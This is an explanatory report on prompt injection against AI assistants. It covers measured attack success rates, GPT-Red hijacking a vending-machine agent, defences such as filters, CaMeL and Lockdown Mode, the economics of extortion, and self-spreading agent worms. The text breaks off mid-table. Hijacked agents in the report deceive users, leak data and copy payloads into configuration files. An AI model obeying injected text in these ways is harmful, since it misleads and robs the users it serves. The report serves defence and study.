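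The bound holds for attackers of about the same skill, but a better attacker could exceed it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models and uses only internally. In a replica of the competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people had done so in 13%. These percentages count scenarios rather than attempts, so they can't be compared with the 0.5% to 8.5% range, but they show that the human participants had missed most of the weaknesses.

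GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, it got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### What a low rate means when attackers can try again

An attacker who can keep trying may not need a high success rate. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

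1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At 8.5% per attempt, ten attempts give a 59% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a payload always works on half of all assistants and never on the rest. The average success rate is 50%, and the formula gives 75% after two attempts. But sending the same email again to an assistant that ignored it would achieve nothing, so the true figure stays at 50%.

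Published results show the same pattern in a milder form. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured rates. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that its maker publishes at release.

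| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Successful attacks can be heavily concentrated in one scenario. In one of Anthropic's tests, Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With the model's extended reasoning on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine of them would have had at least one successful attack. An attacker therefore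 gains more by finding a vulnerable task than by repeatedly attacking a resistant one.

An attacker who can see why an attempt failed may also improve the next one, making success more likely over time. But the user, the provider or the model may detect repeated attacks. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, apart from sudden jumps that seemed to follow the discovery of an effective template.

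The formula is less useful for an attacker who sends one email to many people. If each assistant that reads it has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the email will hijack an average of five assistants in a thousand, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Independence affects only the spread around that average. If everyone uses the same assistant, the email might work for dozens of recipients or for none.

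### Six thousand emails without a leak

The contest over the assistant Fiu, which Irarrázaval described in June 2026, looks more reassuring because none of the more than 6,000 emails extracted the secret. If each email had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail would have been less than one in ten trillion. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

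But these emails were far from independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Fiu also processed the emails in batches at first, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that Fiu processed each email in a fresh context.

Fiu also gave entrants little feedback, because answering every email would have cost too much. Computing for the contest cost more than $500 even without replies. Irarrázaval would have preferred Fiu to reply to everyone, and considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate attempts. Participants in Gray Swan's competition, by contrast, saw how the agent responded each time.

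The contest does show that a strong model with a few short rules can withstand thousands of strangers working blind, some of whom posed as administrators or incident investigators or wrote in other languages. Many real attackers work blind too, so in this respect the contest is more realistic than the competition. Persistence also attracts attention, as when Google's fraud detection suspended Fiu's mailbox for three days.

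The success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Fiu, varied with how the model was used. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against it in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer screen with extended reasoning on, the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

### Newer models

The models in the competition are now old, but AI companies test newer ones on attacks that Gray Swan collected in further rounds. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used 1,810 attacks from that quarter and April.

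| Model | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's, so GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with the Claude figures. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards that would have favoured those competitors. Still, both companies were testing their own products on stored attacks, and a new attacker might find one that isn't among them.

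In September, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on this benchmark. The company has since released a successor (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The comparable figures for Google's models come from outside the company. When Gray Swan reran its successful attacks, they worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but warns against comparing its result with those of the other models because the attacks came from a round in which participants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro.

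Which model resists attacks better depends on the task. Claude Mythos 5 resisted the Gray Swan attacks better than Claude Sonnet 5. But in Anthropic's browser test, where professional testers' attacks appeared on web pages, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

The most relevant tests for email are those OpenAI ran on its "dots", which are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and handle a user's email, calendar and other accounts. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. OpenAI then let the attacker revise one email at a time in response to the dot's behaviour, and none of 2,638 attempts succeeded.

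These results are impressive, but OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's methods to train GPT-6 Astra, so the results are weaker evidence than success against a new attacker would be.

Human testers, who often posed as colleagues or online services, found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. The dots resisted hidden instructions and generally did not send data to outside domains. OpenAI changed its rules on confirmation and retested some scenarios. It says the remaining attacks typically need a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and are often hard to reproduce.

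### Smaller and open-weight models

Many products use smaller models because they are cheaper and faster. In the competition, attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models.

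Newer small models may be more robust than older large ones. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in the competition than its Nova 1 Premier. OpenAI also planted a message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information, and tested whether models would follow them. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol took the specified unauthorised action 52% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 11%. GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Luna never did.

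Open-weight models were generally among the easier targets in the competition, but they are not consistently easier to attack than closed models. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists results for LivePI, a May 2026 benchmark of indirect injection, on its page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. Attacks on the two open-weight models it covers succeeded 16.6% of the time against Kimi K2.5 and 27.8% against GLM-5. The rates for closed models were 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

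The benchmark's email attacks succeeded less often against both open-weight models than against two of the three closed ones. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* reports a 6% success rate against each open-weight model, compared with 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. With 50 tests per model, 2% is one successful attack, so small differences mean little.

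Extended reasoning may help some models resist attacks. In Gray Swan's reruns, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning lowered the success rate of coding attacks from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised that of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%.

### Blackmail and deception as the attacker's goal

None of these tests lists blackmail among the attacker's goals. The newer Gray Swan scenarios cover theft of private data, destruction of data, system compromise and unwanted payments. OpenAI's attack emails were meant to make dots disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments.

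Most attacks in the original competition involved deceiving the user. In the urgent email scenario, the user would believe that nothing needs attention. Some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. The thousands of successful attacks are therefore good evidence that a hijacked agent can deceive by omission or by giving a false account. No real user read the replies, so the competition did not measure whether users would believe them.

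The published rates are most useful for assessing the first step of blackmail, which is extracting private data. They probably overstate the chance that an injected email could make an assistant threaten its user. Gray Swan chose harmful actions closely related to the agent's existing task, such as marking an email as read during a search for urgent mail. A demand for money would stand out much more, and many models are trained not to write one. A visible threat would also fail the competition's concealment test.

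Nobody seems to have published a test in which an email orders an AI assistant to blackmail the mailbox's owner. Researchers could measure how often this attack succeeds by using Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, which already include a mailbox with a compromising secret, and adding an email with the kind of payload that Gray Swan's participants have shown to be effective.

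## What defences prevent and what they leave open

Developers can try to stop an injected instruction by filtering text before it reaches the model, training the model to ignore the instruction, designing the assistant so that outside text cannot change its plan, or restricting the actions the model can trigger. Large products usually combine several of these defences. Each helps against only some harms. For example, a defence that keeps tax records inside an account may not prevent a false warning in a summary.

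### Filtering and marking outside text

A filter is usually a small model trained on examples of injections and ordinary text. It reads each email, file or web page before the assistant does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini filters a user's mail and files. Gemini leaves out any items that look malicious and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if they all look malicious. The user sees a notice that links to a help page.

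Filters are easy to add because the developer doesn't have to change the main model, but an attacker can reword an attack so that the filter misses it. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an order. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

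In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often using a fixed set of known attacks. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat it and used ample computing power to revise their attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including three of the four injection filters. The rate for the fourth, PIGuard, was 71%.

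In the filter tests, the attacker could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt, an advantage few criminals would have. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker only a count of its successes and six rounds to improve. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini and protected by PIGuard, a standard attack never succeeded, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the revised attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time.

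Filters can also remove text that the user needs. Even when nobody was attacking, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half for every model. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude.

Developers can also leave outside text in place and help the model identify its source. Spotlighting marks the text as data, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the text. Both need few resources, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time, while standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

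### Training the model to rank instructions

AI companies also train models to rank instructions by source. They use conversations in which, for example, a web page contains instructions that conflict with the user's, and they reward the model for doing what the user asked. This requires no separate filter, and the model can still use the facts on the page.

A model trained on examples of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. Meta SecAlign, which was trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a model from the same family sent unauthorised replies more often than the ordinary version did. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where only training that kept searching for new attacks produced real robustness.

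OpenAI trained an attack model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it when an injection worked. The models defending against it were rewarded for resisting the injection and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss in its ordinary abilities.

This robustness carries over only partly to other attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse against the attacks Gray Swan had collected. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less practice with images and attacks that take several turns.

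Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, also trained an attacker and a defender together, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, for both roles. The training had three stages:

1. The attacker learned from examples of successful attacks.
2. The attacker and defender trained against each other. The attacker could inject text several times during a task and revise it in response to what the defender did. Each side also faced earlier versions of its opponent, so that the defender would not forget how to resist old attacks.
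3. The trained attackers targeted two stronger models. Zhang and colleagues kept the runs in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate them.

In 1,187 test cases, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from the third stage, since attacks still succeeded 25.8% of the time after the second. The share of tasks the model completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. When there was no attack, the model completed 80.5% of tasks, up from 77.9% before training.

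This is a promising answer to Nasr and colleagues' criticism, but the 0.2% is for one attacker. When four trained attackers each tried twice, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. On a separate benchmark with attacks by GPT-5.4, the success rate fell from 37.4% to 14.1%, a much smaller improvement. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on larger models, which may need it less. Only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test succeeded against GPT-5.4, which did not have this training.

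### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. It doesn't need to recognise an injection. Willison explains CaMeL with an example from its paper, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

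1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the notes but never shows them to the planning model.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes. It has no tools and can only return the name and the address.
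4. The software tags both answers as having come from the notes.
5. Before sending the document, the software checks the tags against a security policy. If the user's policy treats the address as trusted, the document goes out. If not, the software can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to add an order to forward the user's whole inbox. Nothing happens, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model cannot call a tool. If the attacker instead replaces Bob's address with their own, the quarantined model may return the false address. Willison's original design would then send the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from an untrusted file, so the software can stop and ask the user. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection reaching the quarantined model can change only the value of a variable.

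An attacker could still do harm by changing a value, such as replacing the document's name so that Bob receives the wrong file. To prevent that, the policy would also have to check whether Bob may read the file.

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested. Rewording an attack does not get around CaMeL as long as its policies are correct. But on four of the five models, it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by more than any other defence did, including PIGuard and ProtectAI, which reduced it by a quarter to a half.

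CaMeL's limitations come largely from planning before it reads any data. It is well suited to a request to pay the bill in a particular file, because the plan is clear and the software can fill in the amount later. But it is poorly suited to a request to do everything on an online to-do list, because the planning model would have to read the list to know what to do. Ma and colleagues point out that people typically leave at least some of the details to the agent.

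CaMeL is also much slower than filters and reminders, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Somebody has to write and update its security policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they may start agreeing to everything.

Some less strict designs reduce task completion by less. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time for any type of request. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that proposes several such designs, all of which deliberately prevent the agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

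### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned their tasks. The user asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

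The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step to email the data. The agents had no security policies in this test. Even a policy against untrusted addresses might not have helped, because the messaging agent treated the address as part of its user's request.

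Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new channels. The extra protection made the agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models. The small difference between 0.2% and 0.0% suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited this weakness, although an attacker who knew about it could target it.

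### Blocking links and limiting tools

Other defences assume that the model may already be following the attacker's instructions and try to stop the resulting action. Many of the thefts researchers demonstrated sent private data out inside a web address.

A list of trusted websites does not fully prevent data theft through links. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link to a trusted site may redirect to an attacker's. Rehberger also found ways to exploit trusted sites themselves. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public web pages, compiled by a program with no access to users' conversations. If the address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain one user's secret, and ChatGPT can open it automatically. If not, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

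This check protects the data in the address. It doesn't show whether the page's content is trustworthy, so an injection on a well-known public page would pass it.

Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which blocks the route EchoLeak used. Google also removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers. This can prevent some phishing but would not have stopped the fake Gmail warning Figueroa described, which gave a phone number instead of a link.

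ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes further. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people with high security needs, such as executives. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages and cannot use agent mode or download files. This removes many of the ways an attacker could get data out, but also many of the features that make an agent useful. The setting does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

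Developers can also limit which tools an agent may use and in what order. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that enforces such rules for Gemini. Google can change a rule much faster than it can retrain a model, which helps when someone discovers a new attack. The rules also apply no matter how persuasive the injected text is.

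### Asking the user

An assistant can ask the user before taking an action that is only sometimes legitimate. Gemini, for instance, may ask before deleting calendar events, and ChatGPT's agent may ask before making a purchase. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a system OpenAI calls Safe Url may show the user what would be sent, or block the transfer and have ChatGPT try another way.

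Users are better protected when they see the actual data than when they see a request worded by the hijacked agent. But even accurate requests lose their value if there are too many. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can teach people to click through without thinking. Experience doesn't guarantee protection either. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

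Confirmation therefore works best for a few serious actions, with other software preventing anything the user would never want.

### Whether the problem can be fully solved

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI and Google all doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. David C, writing for the Centre, thinks it may never have a remedy as dependable as the one for SQL injection. OpenAI compares it to scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish, writing for Google, says it is not a problem a company can solve once and move on from. CaMeL does not fully solve it either, according to its own paper.

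David C advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. OpenAI expects to keep reducing that risk by repeatedly finding attacks and training against them, and wants people eventually to trust its agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. Both could be right about different uses. A person might accept a small risk when an agent books a restaurant, while a bank might reject the same risk for an agent that approves loans.

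OpenAI made its statement before its GPT-6 Astra agents resisted every attack email in the company's automated tests. Those results show how much training has improved, but an attack that nobody has tried could still succeed. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* still warns that the industry has not fully addressed the injection risks of some features that connect to the internet.

Doubts about defences apply most strongly to general-purpose assistants, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue must often act on claims they cannot check. Some narrower guarantees are possible. For example, an email cannot make an assistant send a payment if the assistant has no payment tool.

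### Which defences help against which harms

The table matches the main harms to the defences that do most against them. Training and filters reduce all four, but with no guarantee.

| Harm | Most useful defences | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data leaves through a link or image | Link checks and Lockdown Mode | The data leaves by another route, such as email |
| Private data leaves by email or a connected app | Less access to private data, limits on recipients, CaMeL | The assistant sends data to someone the rules allow |
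| The assistant pays, deletes or sends something without permission | Limits on tools, CaMeL, confirmation | A permitted action has false details, or the user approves it carelessly |
| The assistant gives the user a false statement or a threat | Training and filters | The payload gets past both |

Data theft requires all three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. Unauthorised actions require a tool, which software can block. These defences don't stop an attacker from making the assistant say something false, because it can do so in an ordinary answer, without sending data out or using a forbidden tool.

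Suppose a user asks an assistant protected by CaMeL to summarise a stranger's email. The plan is to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. If the email contains a payload, the quarantined model may add a false security alert to the summary. Every step still follows the plan, so the software has nothing to block. Lockdown Mode has the same gap. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* notes that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer.

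A threat could reach the user in the same way. CaMeL might make the threat less convincing because the quarantined model receives only what the plan gives it. A payload in a stranger's message could make the model quote a secret from another message if it reads the whole morning's mail together, but not if it reads one email at a time. Lockdown Mode helps less here because it leaves ChatGPT's memory and uploaded files available.

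CaMeL's tags might also help users spot false statements if the product displayed the tags. An alert labelled as text from a stranger's email would be easier to doubt. But a label would not necessarily protect people. In Li and colleagues' experiment, security warnings often made participants trust the agent more.

### What users and organisations can do now

The simplest precaution is to give an agent access only to what the task needs. OpenAI suggests using its browser agent in logged-out mode for holiday research, so that the agent isn't signed in to the user's accounts. An attacker who takes control of the agent through an injection then has much less to steal. OpenAI also advises users to watch the agent work on sensitive sites, such as a bank's.

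Specific requests are also safer than open-ended ones. OpenAI warns against telling an agent to review all emails and take whatever action is needed. Ma and colleagues found that, on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise types of request. Newer models resist attacks far better, but the same pattern is plausible for them too, because a vague request makes it easier for the attacker's instruction to look like part of the task.

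People who handle secrets that others might exploit can turn on Lockdown Mode under Security in ChatGPT's settings, where it is available, and can switch it off for a single chat. Before approving an action, a user should check the recipient and the data, not just the agent's description. If a summary contains an alarming message or a demand, the user should open the original email and contact the company or person using contact details the assistant did not supply.

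Organisations have more options because they can change the system around the model. David C recommends first working out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, then using ordinary software to prevent it. David C also advises being suspicious of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off all connected apps. OpenAI tells administrators to allow only trusted apps and to avoid actions that create or change something an attacker might be able to see. For example, a comment on a public project could leak data as effectively as an email.

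Organisations should keep records of what the assistant read, what it produced and which tools it called. Attackers often need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

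## What determines how widely the attacks could spread

Criminals will probably use hijacked assistants for extortion only if it earns them more than the alternatives. The expected return is roughly the number of people reached, times the chance that an assistant obeys, times the chance that the victim pays, times the average payment, minus costs.

### An attacker's expected return

Some costs arise once, such as a subscription to an injection tool. Others recur with every hijacked assistant, such as the time it takes to search a mailbox and deal with the victim. The expected return is then

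*Np*(*qV* − *c*) − *F*

Here *N* is the number of people whose assistants read the payload, *p* is the chance that an assistant follows it, and *q* is the chance of payment. *V* is the average payment, *c* is the cost per hijacked assistant, and *F* is the one-off cost.

A hypothetical attacker spends $500 on an email that 100,000 people's assistants read. If one assistant in a thousand obeys it, the attacker hijacks 100 assistants. The hijacked assistants could make payments directly, vouch for a false invoice, or copy emails for use in blackmail. All the figures in the table are invented.

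| | Theft | Fraud | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | The assistant's payment goes through | The user pays the false invoice | The mailbox contains a damaging secret and the user pays |
| Chance of that | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Average payment | $200 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Expected takings per hijacked assistant | $60 | $25 | $20 |
| Cost per hijacked assistant | $1 | $5 | $15 |
| Expected return | $5,400 | $1,500 | $0 |

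If the email reached twice as many people, theft would earn $11,300 and extortion only $500. If the chance of payment doubled instead, theft would earn $11,400 and extortion $2,000. Extortion depends more on the chance of payment because the attacker has to spend time on each victim. If that chance fell to 0.5%, an extortionist would lose $5 on every hijacked assistant, and reaching more people would only increase the loss.

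A larger demand has the same effect in the formula as a higher chance of payment, but fewer victims will pay it. Extortion is more profitable when the attacker can choose rich victims with a lot to lose. If one executive in five would pay $50,000, each hijacked assistant would be worth $10,000 on average, enough to cover weeks of work on each victim. But if assistants obeyed the injected instructions at the same rate, the attacker would need to reach about a thousand such executives to hijack one assistant, or find a much more effective payload.

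### How many people the attacks could reach

Agents with access to mail and money became consumer products in 2026. OpenAI launched Dots for Pro subscribers in September and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots are now also available worldwide on several business plans and are on by default for large organisations. There seems to be no public count of Dots users.

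A Dot can notice that a television the user bought is now cheaper elsewhere and, once the user approves, start a refund request. Such tasks require it to read a lot of private material. Ortiz reports that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the US now have Wallet, a feature that makes purchases with the user's approval.

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who created a Muse use it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). Many connect their email or calendar. More than a quarter of the engaged users who bought things through Muse spent an average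 of over $200 per purchase.

Whether an attacker can reach someone with a Muse account depends on what Muse reads for them. Someone who uses Muse only for shopping may be exposed to a malicious web page, but not to malicious instructions in an email that Muse never reads.

The number of users could grow quickly. Meta is building capacity to serve over a billion people within a few years, and its existing apps have 3.64 billion daily users, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects to offer a mass-market agent to billions of people "someday". *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. The fee gives Meta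 a reason to make buying easy, though widespread fraud would deter buyers.

In the August 2026 blog post *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler suggests that attackers may already be compiling lists of addresses and waiting until enough people have connected agents to their inboxes. There is no direct evidence that anyone is holding back such an attack. If attackers are waiting, the lack of large attacks so far would be weak evidence that none will come. But waiting is risky for an attacker, because a provider may fix the flaw or another criminal may use it first.

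### Many products, few models

An attacker can reach more people if the same payload works on many products. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic trading schemes that use language models and found that 12 used OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A weakness in one model can affect every agent built on it. Consumer products may rely on a wider range of models than research prototypes do, but millions of people can still use the same model through a single product.

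Using different models makes it harder for one payload to work everywhere, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends it. But the benefit depends on which models people use. Gray Swan found that attacks on weak models rarely worked on the strongest ones, so moving users from a strong model to a weak one for variety could make them less safe.

Concentration also helps defenders, because a company that runs a model for all its users can improve it for everyone at once. OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red helped GPT-5.6 Sol make six times fewer failures on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection. A company that runs a model can also change the software around it, for example by blocking a route for sending data out, without waiting for users to install anything.

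People who run agents on their own computers do not get this protection automatically. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentWorm* that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has more than 40,000 active installations. None of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls that would have stopped their attack.

A central fix does more against theft than against extortion. It stops the attacker from taking more money or data, but a blackmailer who already has a copy of someone's mail can keep threatening them.

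### Payloads that copy themselves

A computer worm spreads from one machine to another without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 spread across the early internet within hours. An injected prompt can spread in a similar way if it makes an assistant copy it into an outgoing message or a shared file. When another person's assistant follows the instructions in that copy, the cycle repeats, and the attack reaches people whose addresses the attacker never had.

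In 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm, Morris II, that spread between email assistants that search earlier messages when drafting a reply. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* explains that once the search retrieved an infected email, the assistant leaked data and forwarded the payload to the next assistant. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test used simplified assistants in a sandbox. In another 2024 experiment, Prompt Infection, a payload passed directly between models that worked together in one system, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). Spreading this way is easier than spreading between strangers' assistants because the models are supposed to exchange messages.

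Whether a payload keeps spreading depends on how many new assistants each infected one infects on average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, *R*. Suppose an infected assistant writes to 50 people who use similar assistants, and 1% of those assistants obey the payload and pass it on. *R* is then 0.5, and one infection leads to an average of one more in total before the spread stops. At 4%, *R* is 2, and the payload could keep spreading until it ran short of new contacts or the provider intervened. A modest improvement in a model's resistance could therefore stop an outbreak, even if the model still obeyed some payloads.

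In AgentWorm, Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. Their payload, which could arrive through a web page, a skill or a direct message, made an agent write its instructions into the agent's core configuration file, which loads at the start of every session. The agent then passed the instructions to other agents in shared chats. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks succeeded, including 82% of those that used a skill. Chains reached up to five agents and weakened mainly because the models reworded the payload as they passed it on.

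OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on the computer, stopped the attack completely. The result therefore shows a danger of common settings rather than an unavoidable weakness of agents.

Attacks can spread through shared files even when assistants cannot contact each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this with assistants that each worked for one simulated person, kept a private memory, and read or wrote files when that person asked. An infected report could make the assistant of one person, Alice, remember the attacker's goal. When Alice later asked for a handover document, her assistant put the payload into it, and the assistant of another person, Bob, became infected by reading the document.

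Models tend to paraphrase a payload until it stops working. To prevent this, the infected assistant sent each new file to the attacker's server, which inserted an unaltered copy of the payload and returned the file. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households with three to 12 assistants each, starting from one infected file.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs in which the goal passed through at least four assistants in turn |
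|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
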